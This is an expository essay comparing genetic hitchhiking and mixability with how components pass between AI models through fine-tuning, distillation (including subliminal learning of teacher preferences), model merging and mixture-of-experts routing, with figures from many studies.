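The best combination need not contain the most mixable variants. Suppose one site has variants K, L and M, another has X, Y and Z, and each combination has the following fitness:

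| | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| L | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| M | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | |

In an asexual population, the combination of K and X has the highest fitness and displaces all the others. If all nine combinations instead start out equally common and individuals recombine freely in every generation, an individual with K and X usually mates with one that has other variants. Many of its offspring then have K without X or X without K, and do badly. L and Z have the highest average fitness, so they spread. The population ends up with a fitness of 1.07, lower than the asexual population's 1.10.

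That matches the general result of this group's simulations. According to the Simons Foundation's *Why Sex* (2010), they showed that sexual reproduction is worse than asexual reproduction at raising a population's average fitness, but better at raising mixability. The effect appears before the population settles down. *Sex, mixability, and modularity* (Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2010) goes further and argues that variants have separate effects on fitness because of sex. If that is right, mixing produces parts that are good by themselves over time, as well as revealing which parts already are.

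The outcome also depends on which variants are already common. If K and X had started at 70% each, they would have met often enough to win. For this reason, Livnat and Papadimitriou later preferred an average weighted by how common each combination is. When recombination is frequent and differences in fitness are small, a variant's share in the next generation is then approximately

new share = old share × (variant's average fitness / population's average fitness)

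Nick Barton and colleagues pointed out that asexual populations follow the same rule, with whole genotypes in place of variants. Livnat and Papadimitriou agree, but think the sexual version is more interesting because it applies to each gene separately. The amount of mixing therefore determines whether variants or whole genotypes have their own averages.

Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, measured how much mixing improves the test of a variant. They simulated a population of 2,000 with two possible variants at each of 12 sites, which allows 4,096 genotypes. The population began as two clones that differed at every site. At the first site, one variant had a higher average fitness than the other across all 4,096 genotypes, and they recorded whether that variant became more common after one generation.

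| Advantage in average fitness | Better variant gained, no recombination | Better variant gained, free recombination |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% of trials | 60% of trials |
| 5% | 56% of trials | 82% of trials |
| 11% | 64% of trials | 99% of trials |

Without recombination, selection is only between the two clones, so the result depends mostly on the other 11 sites. A larger population doesn't help, because it just contains more copies of the same two genomes. With recombination, each variant occurs in hundreds of combinations, and the good and bad effects of the other sites tend to cancel out. The test works even when the population can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

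These trials covered a single generation, with no mutation and with fitness values drawn largely at random. Vasylenko and colleagues also note that if the fitness of every combination were completely random, a variant's record in the combinations already tried would not help predict how it would do in the rest. Mixing helps to identify good parts only if parts have fairly consistent effects.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues drew on the theory when they designed dropout, a method of training neural networks that temporarily removes a random half of the network's units at each step. Because any unit's partners may be missing, training favours units that are useful in many combinations. This may make the parts less dependent on one another, but it doesn't break their linkage, because the mixing takes place within one network as its weights are adjusted.

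### Hitchhiking in genetic algorithms

Programmers ran into the problem of passengers in the early 1990s while experimenting with genetic algorithms. John Holland had proposed these algorithms in the 1970s as a way to solve problems by imitating sexual evolution. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually written as strings of 0s and 1s. It makes more copies of the better ones, swaps pieces between pairs of them (crossover), and occasionally flips a digit. Holland expected short, useful pieces to spread and then combine into longer ones.

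*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, 1993) described a "royal road" problem that should have been ideal for a genetic algorithm. Each string had 64 digits in eight blocks of eight, and every block made up entirely of 1s earned 8 points. The algorithm only had to find the eight blocks and combine them in one string.

The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the perfect string. A much simpler method, random-mutation hill climbing, needed 6,179. It kept a single string, flipped one random digit at a time, and accepted the change unless the score fell.

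Hitchhiking was at least part of the reason. Suppose one string completes its third block while its fourth is mostly 0s. Its high score makes its copies spread quickly, and the 0s in the fourth block spread with them. Strings with a better start on the fourth block disappear. Once most strings have the same 0s in the same places, crossover just exchanges one 0 for another, and the program has to wait for mutations. The effect was strongest at the positions closest to the completed block, as a geneticist would expect. Howard and Sheppard (2004) note in *The Royal Road Not Taken* that researchers have also proposed other explanations for the algorithm's poor results on this problem.

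Mitchell and colleagues calculated what the algorithm might have achieved. Hill climbing takes about 301 evaluations to complete a block on its own. It wastes more and more of its flips on finished blocks as it goes on, so eight blocks should take about

301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549 evaluations

An idealized genetic algorithm would try a new random string each time, set aside any completed block it found and immediately join it to the others. There is a 1 in 256 chance that a given block is complete in a random string, so this would take about

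256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 696 evaluations

No real program can do this, because it would have to know in advance which blocks matter. The comparison suggests that mixing is valuable because it tests each part independently. The real algorithm had crossover, but selection was so quick that the tests stopped being independent.

To reduce hitchhiking, Mitchell and colleagues recommended larger populations, weaker selection and enough crossover to combine good blocks soon after they appear. In one version they used a population of 2,000, reduced the rewards for good strings and put 24 meaningless digits between neighbouring blocks so that crossover would separate the blocks more often. Hitchhiking fell significantly, and the population kept examples of all eight blocks throughout each run. In another version, with 16 blocks and no spacing, the genetic algorithm reached the intermediate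 stages much faster than hill climbing, but neither method completed the string within a million evaluations.

### Evolving neurons instead of networks

A few years later, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen applied selection directly to parts of neural networks in a system called SANE, described in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Symbiotic Evolution* (1996). Most earlier programs that evolved networks had scored whole networks and bred from the best. SANE instead kept a population of single neurons. Each neuron was a list of weighted connections to the network's inputs and outputs.

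In every generation, SANE repeatedly assembled randomly chosen neurons into a network, tested the network on a task and assigned its score to every neuron in it. After many such tests, each neuron's fitness was its average score over all the networks that had included it. SANE then bred from the neurons with the highest averages, recombining their lists of connections and adding mutations.

Averaging limits hitchhiking. Suppose differences in the other neurons give network scores a standard deviation of 20 points. A useless neuron's score could easily be 20 points too high after one test, but after 16 tests with different partners, the typical error in its average would be about 5 points. A useless neuron that happened to be in one excellent network would then usually have a lower average than a useful neuron from the same network.

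SANE therefore went further than sexual reproduction does, because two neurons from the same network could leave different numbers of copies, each according to its own record. This made the Price equation's covariance within networks nonzero, whereas it is zero when developers copy a checkpoint. SANE still tested whole networks, so the network remained the interactor even while selection acted on neurons.

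An early comparison used the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. SANE learned it in about half the time of GENITOR, a method that evolved whole networks. Moriarty and Miikkulainen reported in 1997 that SANE also kept more variety in its population than methods based on whole networks. A network needs neurons that do different jobs, so a population of copies of one excellent neuron would be useless. When one type became too common, networks contained too many neurons of that type and scored poorly, which lowered the type's average score.

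The 1997 version also had a second population of "blueprints", which recorded combinations of neurons that had worked well together. Random assembly had kept breaking up good combinations, and the blueprints let selection act on combinations as well as on individual neurons.

Faustino Gomez and Miikkulainen dealt with the same weakness differently in a system called Enforced SubPopulations, or ESP. It kept a separate population for each position in the network, and neurons bred only with others from the same position. Each neuron was still placed in networks with many others, but these were always of the same few kinds. On a harder task with two poles, conventional evolution of whole networks needed about 80,000 trials, SANE 12,600 and ESP 3,800, according to figures Kenneth Stanley and Miikkulainen collected in 2002.

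Selecting neurons sometimes worked worse than selecting whole networks. In a version of the two-pole task that hid the speeds of the cart and poles, the network needed memory of recent events, which connections between its neurons provided. Each neuron's effect therefore depended heavily on which others it was connected to. Gomez, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen reported in 2008 that SANE needed about three times as many trials on this task as ordinary evolution of whole networks, while ESP needed only about a tenth as many as whole-network evolution. SANE's random mixing had made a neuron's average score a poor guide to its value, and ESP made the average informative again by giving each neuron a fixed position.

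The same 2008 paper introduced CoSyNE, which evolved each weight in a separate population and shuffled the weights into new networks in each generation. It needed fewer trials than the other methods in the comparison. Stanley and Miikkulainen's NEAT also did well, needing about 3,600 trials on the easier two-pole task. NEAT scored and selected whole networks, but it also recombined them. It numbered each new connection when it first appeared, so that crossover could match corresponding parts of two networks. Much like ordinary genes, NEAT's neurons and connections were not scored individually and depended on reshuffling to separate them from their neighbours.

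All these networks were tiny, often with fewer than a dozen neurons, and programs could assemble and test thousands of them with little computation. Their parts changed only through breeding and mutation. When SANE placed a neuron in a new network, the neuron had the same weights as when it was scored, whereas further training can alter every component of a modern checkpoint before anyone tests the checkpoint again.

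## How faithfully are components passed from a chosen model to its descendants?

Developers usually train a copied checkpoint further, so B's rise from four models to six might not last. How much of B survives depends on how the developers make the next model. They have five main options, and what a descendant inherits differs a good deal between them:

| | Weights | Internal mechanisms | Behaviour |
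|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | All, unchanged | All | All |
| Fine-tuning | All, as a starting point | Most | Most, apart from what the training changes |
| Long continued training | All, as a starting point | Probably fewer as training goes on | Depends on the new data |
| Distillation | None from the teacher | None directly | Much of it, sometimes including unrelated traits |
| Retraining from scratch | None | None, though similar ones may develop | Similar if the data are similar |

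Training an adapter preserves components almost as faithfully as exact copying, because the original weights stay frozen. With the other methods, descendants can lose components.

### Fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights and can change any of them. To find out whether the old mechanisms still work afterwards, researchers compare the old and new models' activations, the numbers that a layer computes while a model reads a text. They describe these as a sum of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept, such as a joke or a request for a summary. A crosscoder builds one dictionary of features for both models and estimates how much each feature contributes to each model's activations. If a feature contributes almost nothing to one model, it belongs only to the other.

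Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used a crosscoder to compare a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B with the same layer of its chat version. Of 73,728 features, 62,373 (85%) contributed about equally to both models. Only 5 belonged to the base model alone and 134 to the chat model alone, including several that respond to harmful requests. The rest were in between. Two narrower kinds of fine-tuning, one on medical texts and one on reasoning problems, produced no new features by this measure.

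A shared feature can still change. In Gemma, only 61% of shared features had nearly the same direction, or pattern of activations, in both models.

These counts also depend on the tool. An older type of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but 2,132 of them turned out to be in the base model too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders also have the opposite bias, towards shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features matched when feature dictionaries for the same part of Llama 3 8B were built from different random starting points. So the 85% shows that one description fits both models well, but it is not a count of parts that exist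 independently of the dictionary.

The training method strongly affects how faithfully components are passed on. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same base model on the same mathematical data, using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which it gets a reward for correct final answers. Most features survived both methods, but supervised fine-tuning added many new features and dropped a considerable number of old ones, while reinforcement learning did little of either. The pattern was the same in two of Alibaba's Qwen models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

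Abilities outside mathematics followed the same pattern. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 features that had been active most often before training were still in the top 1,000.

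Some inherited features become useful only in a descendant. Shi and colleagues found a few features that helped the reinforcement-trained models answer questions the base models had got wrong. When they strengthened these features in the base Qwen2.5-7B, it correctly answered 56% of the science questions it had previously failed. The base model apparently already had much of what it needed to answer them.

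Fine-tuning changes some parts of a model more than others. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that connections changed mostly in the middle layers and very little in the earliest ones. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a feature dictionary made for the base version of the language model Dream-7B also worked for its instruction-tuned version at all but the deepest of the six layers tested. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that models still stored facts in the same places after post-training. The internal direction associated with truthfulness barely changed, but the one associated with refusing requests did change.

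### Do circuits survive?

A circuit is harder to preserve than a feature because its parts have to keep working together. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied the circuits behind anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They ranked the connections inside the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by how much each contributed to the effect. Among the top 5%, the two versions of each model shared 64% to 66% of their connections.

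Fine-tuning probably doesn't account for most of the one-third difference between the circuits. Even within a single model, the circuits for misleadingly low and misleadingly high numbers shared only 66% to 71% of their connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports similarly modest overlaps between circuits for different versions of the same task in one model.

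Small differences can still matter a lot. When the misleading number was low, the base Qwen model's own circuit reproduced 92% of the anchoring effect, but a circuit of the same size chosen from the instruction-tuned version's rankings reproduced only 29% of it in the base model. When the number was high, circuits often worked well in both versions.

The size of the parts also affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks within the same model. Circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, overlapped heavily, and in some Gemma 2 models two tasks had identical circuits. But most pairs of tasks shared few parts when the circuits were made of single neurons. Finding the same attention heads in a parent and its descendant is therefore weak evidence that they still do the same job.

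### Long continued training

The longer training goes on, the more chances it has to change a useless part. One cause is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a weight has no effect on the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), nothing pushes it back up. After t steps, it has shrunk to this fraction of its original size:

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. If λ is 0.1, an unused weight loses about 1% of its size in 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which would be reasonable for fine-tuning. At 0.0003, which is closer to the rates used in training from scratch, it loses 26% in 10,000 steps and 95% in 100,000. A short round of fine-tuning might therefore barely affect a passenger that long training would almost erase.

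A part that doesn't change the evaluation score may still affect the training loss. Training can then strengthen it, weaken it or change what it does.

Losses can also add up over several rounds of training. If each round displaced 5.7% of the remaining original top features, the larger loss in *SAEPO*, half would have left the top 1,000 after about 12 rounds. At 2.9%, the smaller loss, it would take about 24. These are rough estimates, because a feature that leaves the top 1,000 may still exist, and later rounds may do more or less damage than the first.

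Newly acquired features may be less stable than old ones. Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints during training and listed the 50 features that most distinguished each one from the base model. Many of the same features stayed on the list under supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning, successive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end of training. The missing features may still have been in the model but ranked below the top 50.

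### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, developers train a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student gets none of the teacher's weights. B doesn't affect the teacher's outputs, so distillation can't pass it to the student. The student will still have B if it started from another model that has it.

However, a trait that does affect the outputs can pass to the student even if it is irrelevant to the task. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen through data with no obvious connection to the trait, and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded answers containing anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest without giving it the instruction. When they asked the student for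 its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a version of this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The original model chose cats 3.1% of the time. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose them 2.9% of the time, and one trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher chose them 91.1% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a simple geometric explanation. Treat all of a model's weights as one point in a space with a very large number of dimensions. Fine-tuning has moved the teacher a distance ε from the shared starting point, in a direction d of length 1. Training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student by a small step u. The squared distance between them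 changes by

|u|² − 2ε(u·d)

The term u·d is positive if the student's step is partly in the direction the teacher moved. For a small enough step, the second term is larger than the first and the student gets closer to the teacher. If ε is 1 and the student takes a step of length 0.1 at 60 degrees to the teacher's direction, the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.91. Although the student is learning only to produce similar numbers, the same step can also bring its opinion of cats closer to the teacher's. In a model with different starting weights, the weight at the same position usually does something different, so moving it in the same direction may not have the same effect.

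Shared ancestry turns out to be a great help but not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Some versions had the same random weights before training began, and some had read the same data in the same order. Tang and colleagues counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more than every student in a comparison group without a biased teacher did:

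| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect was usually tiny between unrelated versions, though one student gained 61.1 points. Related models had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of finished text. Other experiments have found no transfer between unrelated models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from a different family.

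Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adapters, which can change each set of weights in only a few directions and are usually trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In its tests, the effect was strongest when the number of directions was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest adapters had the strongest effect when each type of adapter was trained at its best learning rate. With about 25,800 number sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter. More data strengthened the effect, and Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M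 with full fine-tuning. The effect therefore doesn't require adapters, but they make it much easier to produce.

The transfer is also easy to disrupt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when given the same introductory instructions as in training, but only 12.9% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed the transfer. They also found that the trait depended mainly on the rare tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things, about 5% to 18% of the total. Mixing data from several teachers also mostly prevented the transfer, much as mixing genes from different parents can separate a passenger from a useful gene.

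Students can acquire a teacher's biases and skills as well as its favourite animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* describes students that acquired a teacher's preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice tests. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, with a shift of at most about 10 percentage points. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student from the same base model, trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, reached about 44%, while a comparison student stayed at 26.6%. In a second version, with a new teacher and adapters only on the attention layers, the student reached 59.8%. A student from a different model family gained almost nothing.

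A developer who chooses a teacher for its skill at one task may therefore also pass on an irrelevant trait, which is a kind of hitchhiking. But a student can acquire a trait without inheriting a component. In many of these experiments, the teacher's preference came from an instruction in its prompt, so its weights contained no new part to pass on. Nief and colleagues traced the preference in some of their students to early layers, at the position of the model's own name in the introductory instructions. Training had apparently created a new mechanism in these students that reproduced the teacher's behaviour.

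These experiments also give indirect evidence about long training. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different points in the same training run. A teacher made from the checkpoint at step 85,000 influenced later checkpoints more strongly than the one it came from. Tens of thousands of further training steps did not remove whatever allowed the student to respond to the teacher, and apparently strengthened it.

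### Retraining from scratch

When developers train a new model from random weights, a part like B is lost unless training happens to produce it again, even if they reuse the old model's data, code and architecture.

Similar parts may still develop independently. The weak transfer between unrelated versions of Pythia suggests that separately trained models can share some internal structure. Dolphins and sharks likewise have similar fins, although neither inherited them from the other. A matching feature in two models is therefore evidence of inheritance only if there is a record of weights passing between them or the match is too detailed to be a coincidence.

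*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a model that uses all its weights for every token with one that uses only some of its weights. The two differed internally much more than a base model and its fine-tuned version usually do. Some features that the crosscoder found in both models had opposite directions. Two models with the same architecture would probably have more in common.

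### Useless parts that persist

The best-known useless parts are in the vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, and the model has a set of weights for each token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller dataset, so the list can include tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. These are often called glitch tokens, because a model given one may produce nonsense.

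Glitch tokens can persist from one release to the next. According to *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 use the same tokenizer and share 1,827 glitch tokens. OpenAI presumably reused the tokenizer because it worked well on ordinary text, and the bad vocabulary entries hitchhiked with the good ones. The overlap doesn't show that GPT-4 inherited any weights, because two separately trained models with the same tokenizer could easily have trouble with the same rare tokens. Two Llama 2 models and a related model, Vicuna, also share a tokenizer but had different patterns of glitch tokens, so the tokenizer isn't the only influence.

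When developers do reuse the weights, a glitch token should be hard to get rid of. If the token never appears in the new data, the training loss doesn't depend on the weights used to read it. Only weight decay would change them, and only very slightly in a short round of fine-tuning.

There is much less evidence about useless parts deeper in the network. The feature comparisons mostly cover features that are active fairly often, and they don't establish which of those are useless. They make it plausible that a part like B would survive fine-tuning, but they don't measure how often that happens.

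### Are the parts of a network linked at all?

In an online discussion of evolutionary metaphors for machine learning, one commenter doubted that hitchhiking would matter much in neural networks. A network's weights are not bound together like neighbouring pieces of DNA, which pass to offspring in bulk. The commenter thought groups of weights might change together, but expected this to be brief and uncommon.

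Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. A useful weight and its useless neighbour therefore get separate adjustments. Even so, the weights aren't fully independent, because one weight can affect many behaviours. That is probably why training on numbers can change a model's favourite animal. Similarly, geneticists call it pleiotropy when one gene influences several traits, and they distinguish this from linkage.

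The objection doesn't apply when developers copy a finished checkpoint, because all the parts are then copied together. Linkage is complete even between parts that training had adjusted separately. How long the effects of hitchhiking last depends on how much training follows the copying.

In the example of the eight checkpoints, selection raises B's share from 50% to 75%. Suppose that B then survives a round of training in a fraction f of the models that have it, and that training never creates B anew. B's share after training is 0.75f, which is higher than the original 50% only if f is more than two thirds. Without selection, B's share would have been 0.5f. Hitchhiking therefore leaves B one and a half times as common as it would otherwise have been, however often training removes it.

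If the developers keep training and copying the models, A no longer raises B's share, because every model now has A. After n rounds, B's share is 0.75fⁿ. B falls below its original share after eight rounds if f is 0.95, and after one if f is 0.5.

This erosion affects some parts more than others. Training might preserve A in every descendant but erase B from half of them, leaving more copies of A than of B. But the developers still copied A and B equally, and the difference arose afterwards, when training overwrote B. This is more like mutation than segregation distortion, because erasing B gives A no extra copies.

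## When do merging and adapters let parts spread separately?

Developers can break the linkage between A and B by making a model from several parents or by copying only part of one. Averaging mixes every part of every parent, whereas developers can move an adapter from one model to another without moving any other part.

### How common is each kind of descent?

In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models (copies with less precise weights) and 14,455 merges among the documented descendants on Hugging Face in February 2026. There was about one merge for every 17 fine-tuned models. The true numbers are probably higher, because fewer than 30% of models on the site name a parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

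Merges are much more common in some families. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), 81 of the 143 models sampled from the Qwen2.5-7B family were merges. The term "merge" also covers more than averaging. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which Wei and colleagues list as a merge, takes its image-reading part from one parent and its language model from another.

Most lineages are short, although Laufer and colleagues found a few families that reached nearly 40 generations. They counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and in about a fifth of them (40,922) the parent was itself a fine-tuned model. Adapters and quantized models had descendants far less often.

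The same study compared the descriptions that developers publish with their models. A child had a different licence from its parent in 15% of cases and a different task in 23%. Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, so developers tend to make the same changes. If the changes were random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent. But these traits are labels, and a developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights.

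### Averaging dilutes what only one parent has

The simplest merge averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base. If d₁ is the first parent's change to a particular weight, d₂ the second's, and so on for N parents, then

merged weight = base weight + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

If this weight changed only in the first parent, the other terms are zero and the merged weight differs from the base by d₁/N. Suppose the weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.80 in one parent, and still 0.50 in two others. The average is 0.60, so a third of the change remains. If the developers then merge the result with two more models that lack the change, a ninth remains.

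*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by comparing three agents that other researchers had made from one base model by reinforcement learning. Training had changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, compared with 46.2% of the tool-using agent's and 54.3% of the long-memory agent's. Adding the changes found in only one agent to the base model made it much better at that agent's job and hardly affected its performance at the other jobs. The same changes helped far less when they were added at a third of their strength.

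In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar problem for Darwin's theory. If offspring were an average of their parents, a rare useful trait would be halved at every cross and soon swamped. Mendel's discovery that genes pass on whole or not at all removed the problem. The biologist Giorgio Gilestro argues in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that averaging brings the problem back for neural networks.

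In the example of the eight checkpoints, suppose A and B are both changes to a shared base, and the developers average the four survivors. All four have A, so the merged model has A at full strength. Three have B, so it has B at three-quarters strength. Copying the survivors would have produced six descendants with B and two without. After averaging, every descendant has the same partial B, so nobody can count copies of B any more, and later selection has no difference in B to act on. B at three-quarters strength might work fully, partly or not at all, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights.

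Averaging doesn't favour any part of a parent over its neighbours, since it multiplies all of that parent's changes by 1/N.

### Merges that beat their parents

A diluted mixture can still be better than any of the models in it. Gilestro trained three adapters on the same base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and then merged them. With a base of 0.5 billion parameters (weights), the merged model's overall accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best single-adapter model. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81. Only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task.

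Sex has a corresponding advantage, which geneticists call the Fisher–Muller effect. One descendant can inherit two useful mutations that arose in different individuals, instead of one mutation displacing the other as in the asexual yeast.

On tasks designed to be hard, the averaged 7-billion-parameter model only matched the best specialist, at 0.41. These tasks needed more of each specialist's skill, so diluting those skills by averaging hurt performance more.

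### Merges that resolve conflicts

In the smallest model, the clearest gain came from a merging method called TIES, which works on one weight at a time. It first discards each parent's smallest changes. For each weight, it then determines whether the remaining changes mostly go up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three parents changed a weight by +0.30, +0.10 and −0.20, TIES would average the two increases to get +0.20, while plain averaging would give about +0.07.

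An attention head that training changed a lot may be passed on nearly whole, while another head from the same parent that training changed only slightly may disappear. This is part-specific differential copying, but it depends on the size and direction of a change, not on whether the change helped. A useless part with large changes could be copied more fully than a useful part with small ones, much as a segregation distorter can spread without helping the organism that carries it.

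Yuan and colleagues instead average a weight if several parents changed it, but keep the change whole, or even enlarge it, if only one parent made it. Their merged model had the best average score among the methods they tested, and it beat the specialists on some tasks. This rule favors unusual parts, so if just one parent had B, the merged model would inherit B at full strength even though B did nothing.

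### Six generations of merging

Most merging experiments stop after one round. Gilestro ran three lineages of language models for six generations from a single base model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each lineage learned the same six skills in a different order, including answering science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each child model started with its parent's adapter and trained on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 of old ones. The population's rule then determined whether the program averaged the child's adapter with another.

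| Rule | Accuracy after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.793 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Always merge with an ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

The population that always merged with another lineage kept up with the unmerged one for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27 and lost skills it had already learned. Optional merging gave a lead at the start (0.68 against 0.60), but the lead didn't last because every lineage would learn all six skills anyway. The program also rejected more and more of the optional merges, until it rejected all of them in the last generation.

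No lineage in these runs died out or multiplied, so nothing could hitchhike. In a further version, the program replaced the worst lineage with a copy of the best, including its whole adapter, after every generation. In that version, runs that never merged reached 0.804 and runs with optional merging reached 0.793.

### Why some models can't merge

Two of the six skills had clashing answer formats. Both involved choosing between two options, but one required "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". A model can't use both formats on the same question, so when parent models use different formats, the merged model's answer must be wrong by at least one parent's standard.

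Gilestro tested this directly with small image classifiers. When two classifiers had learned different labels for the same images, the accuracy of their average fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of relabelled classes grew. Rearranging the networks' units to line up before averaging made almost no difference. In another test, two classifiers each learned classes that the other lacked, with no conflict between them. Each scored about 0.50 alone, but their average scored 0.955 however long they had trained apart, up to 6.4 times the length of their original training.

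Results were similar for language models. Across 39 pairs of adapters, the share of questions on which two parents disagreed moderately predicted how much a merge would lose (a rank correlation of 0.45). The distance between their weights had no detectable relationship with the loss. Similarity in direction between the parents' weight changes at first seemed to be a better predictor, at 0.60, but that correlation dropped to 0.03 once the comparison included parents that had trained on the same questions without any conflict.

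Conflicting conventions don't explain when the six-generation population collapsed. In one version, accuracy started to collapse in the fourth generation, before the clashing skills arrived in the last two. The conflicts made each merge more damaging, but the timing depended on something else that grew with each generation. This could have been the age of the adapters or the number of skills in them, which rose together.

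Gilestro concludes that the unit of inheritance is "a convention, a way of answering a class of questions", more than a set of weights. Two conventions for the same kind of question are then like two variants at one site. This explains well which models can merge, but it is less convincing as an account of what they inherit. B has no effect on any answer, so it can't be a convention, but merging still passes on its weights. A convention also has no definite place in the file, so a developer can't copy it without copying some weights.

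### Routing keeps specialists whole

Developers can avoid dilution by keeping the specialists separate and adding a router that selects which specialist handles each input. On the hard tasks where averaging scored 0.41, Gilestro got 0.50 by sending each question to the right specialist. With a different base model, routing scored 0.33 and averaging 0.17.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain several alternative versions of some layers, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. *MixtureKit* (2025) describes software that can build such a model from ordinary fine-tuned models. It averages the layers they share and keeps each parent model's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, as an expert. Each parent therefore passes on some parts intact and others only as part of an average.

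Once a part is an expert, developers can replace it and keep the other experts. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes replacing a model's coding expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. Coding scores rose by 16.5 points, and scores in other subjects hardly changed. The new model contains copies of the other experts but not of the old coding one. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can also subtract one expert's contribution exactly, if they combined the shared layers by simple averaging.

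Developers can also copy an expert within a single model. The method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) identifies experts that a model uses much more often on hazardous material than on general text. It duplicates them, weakens the originals, and trains the model so that the hazardous knowledge moves into the duplicates, which developers can then remove.

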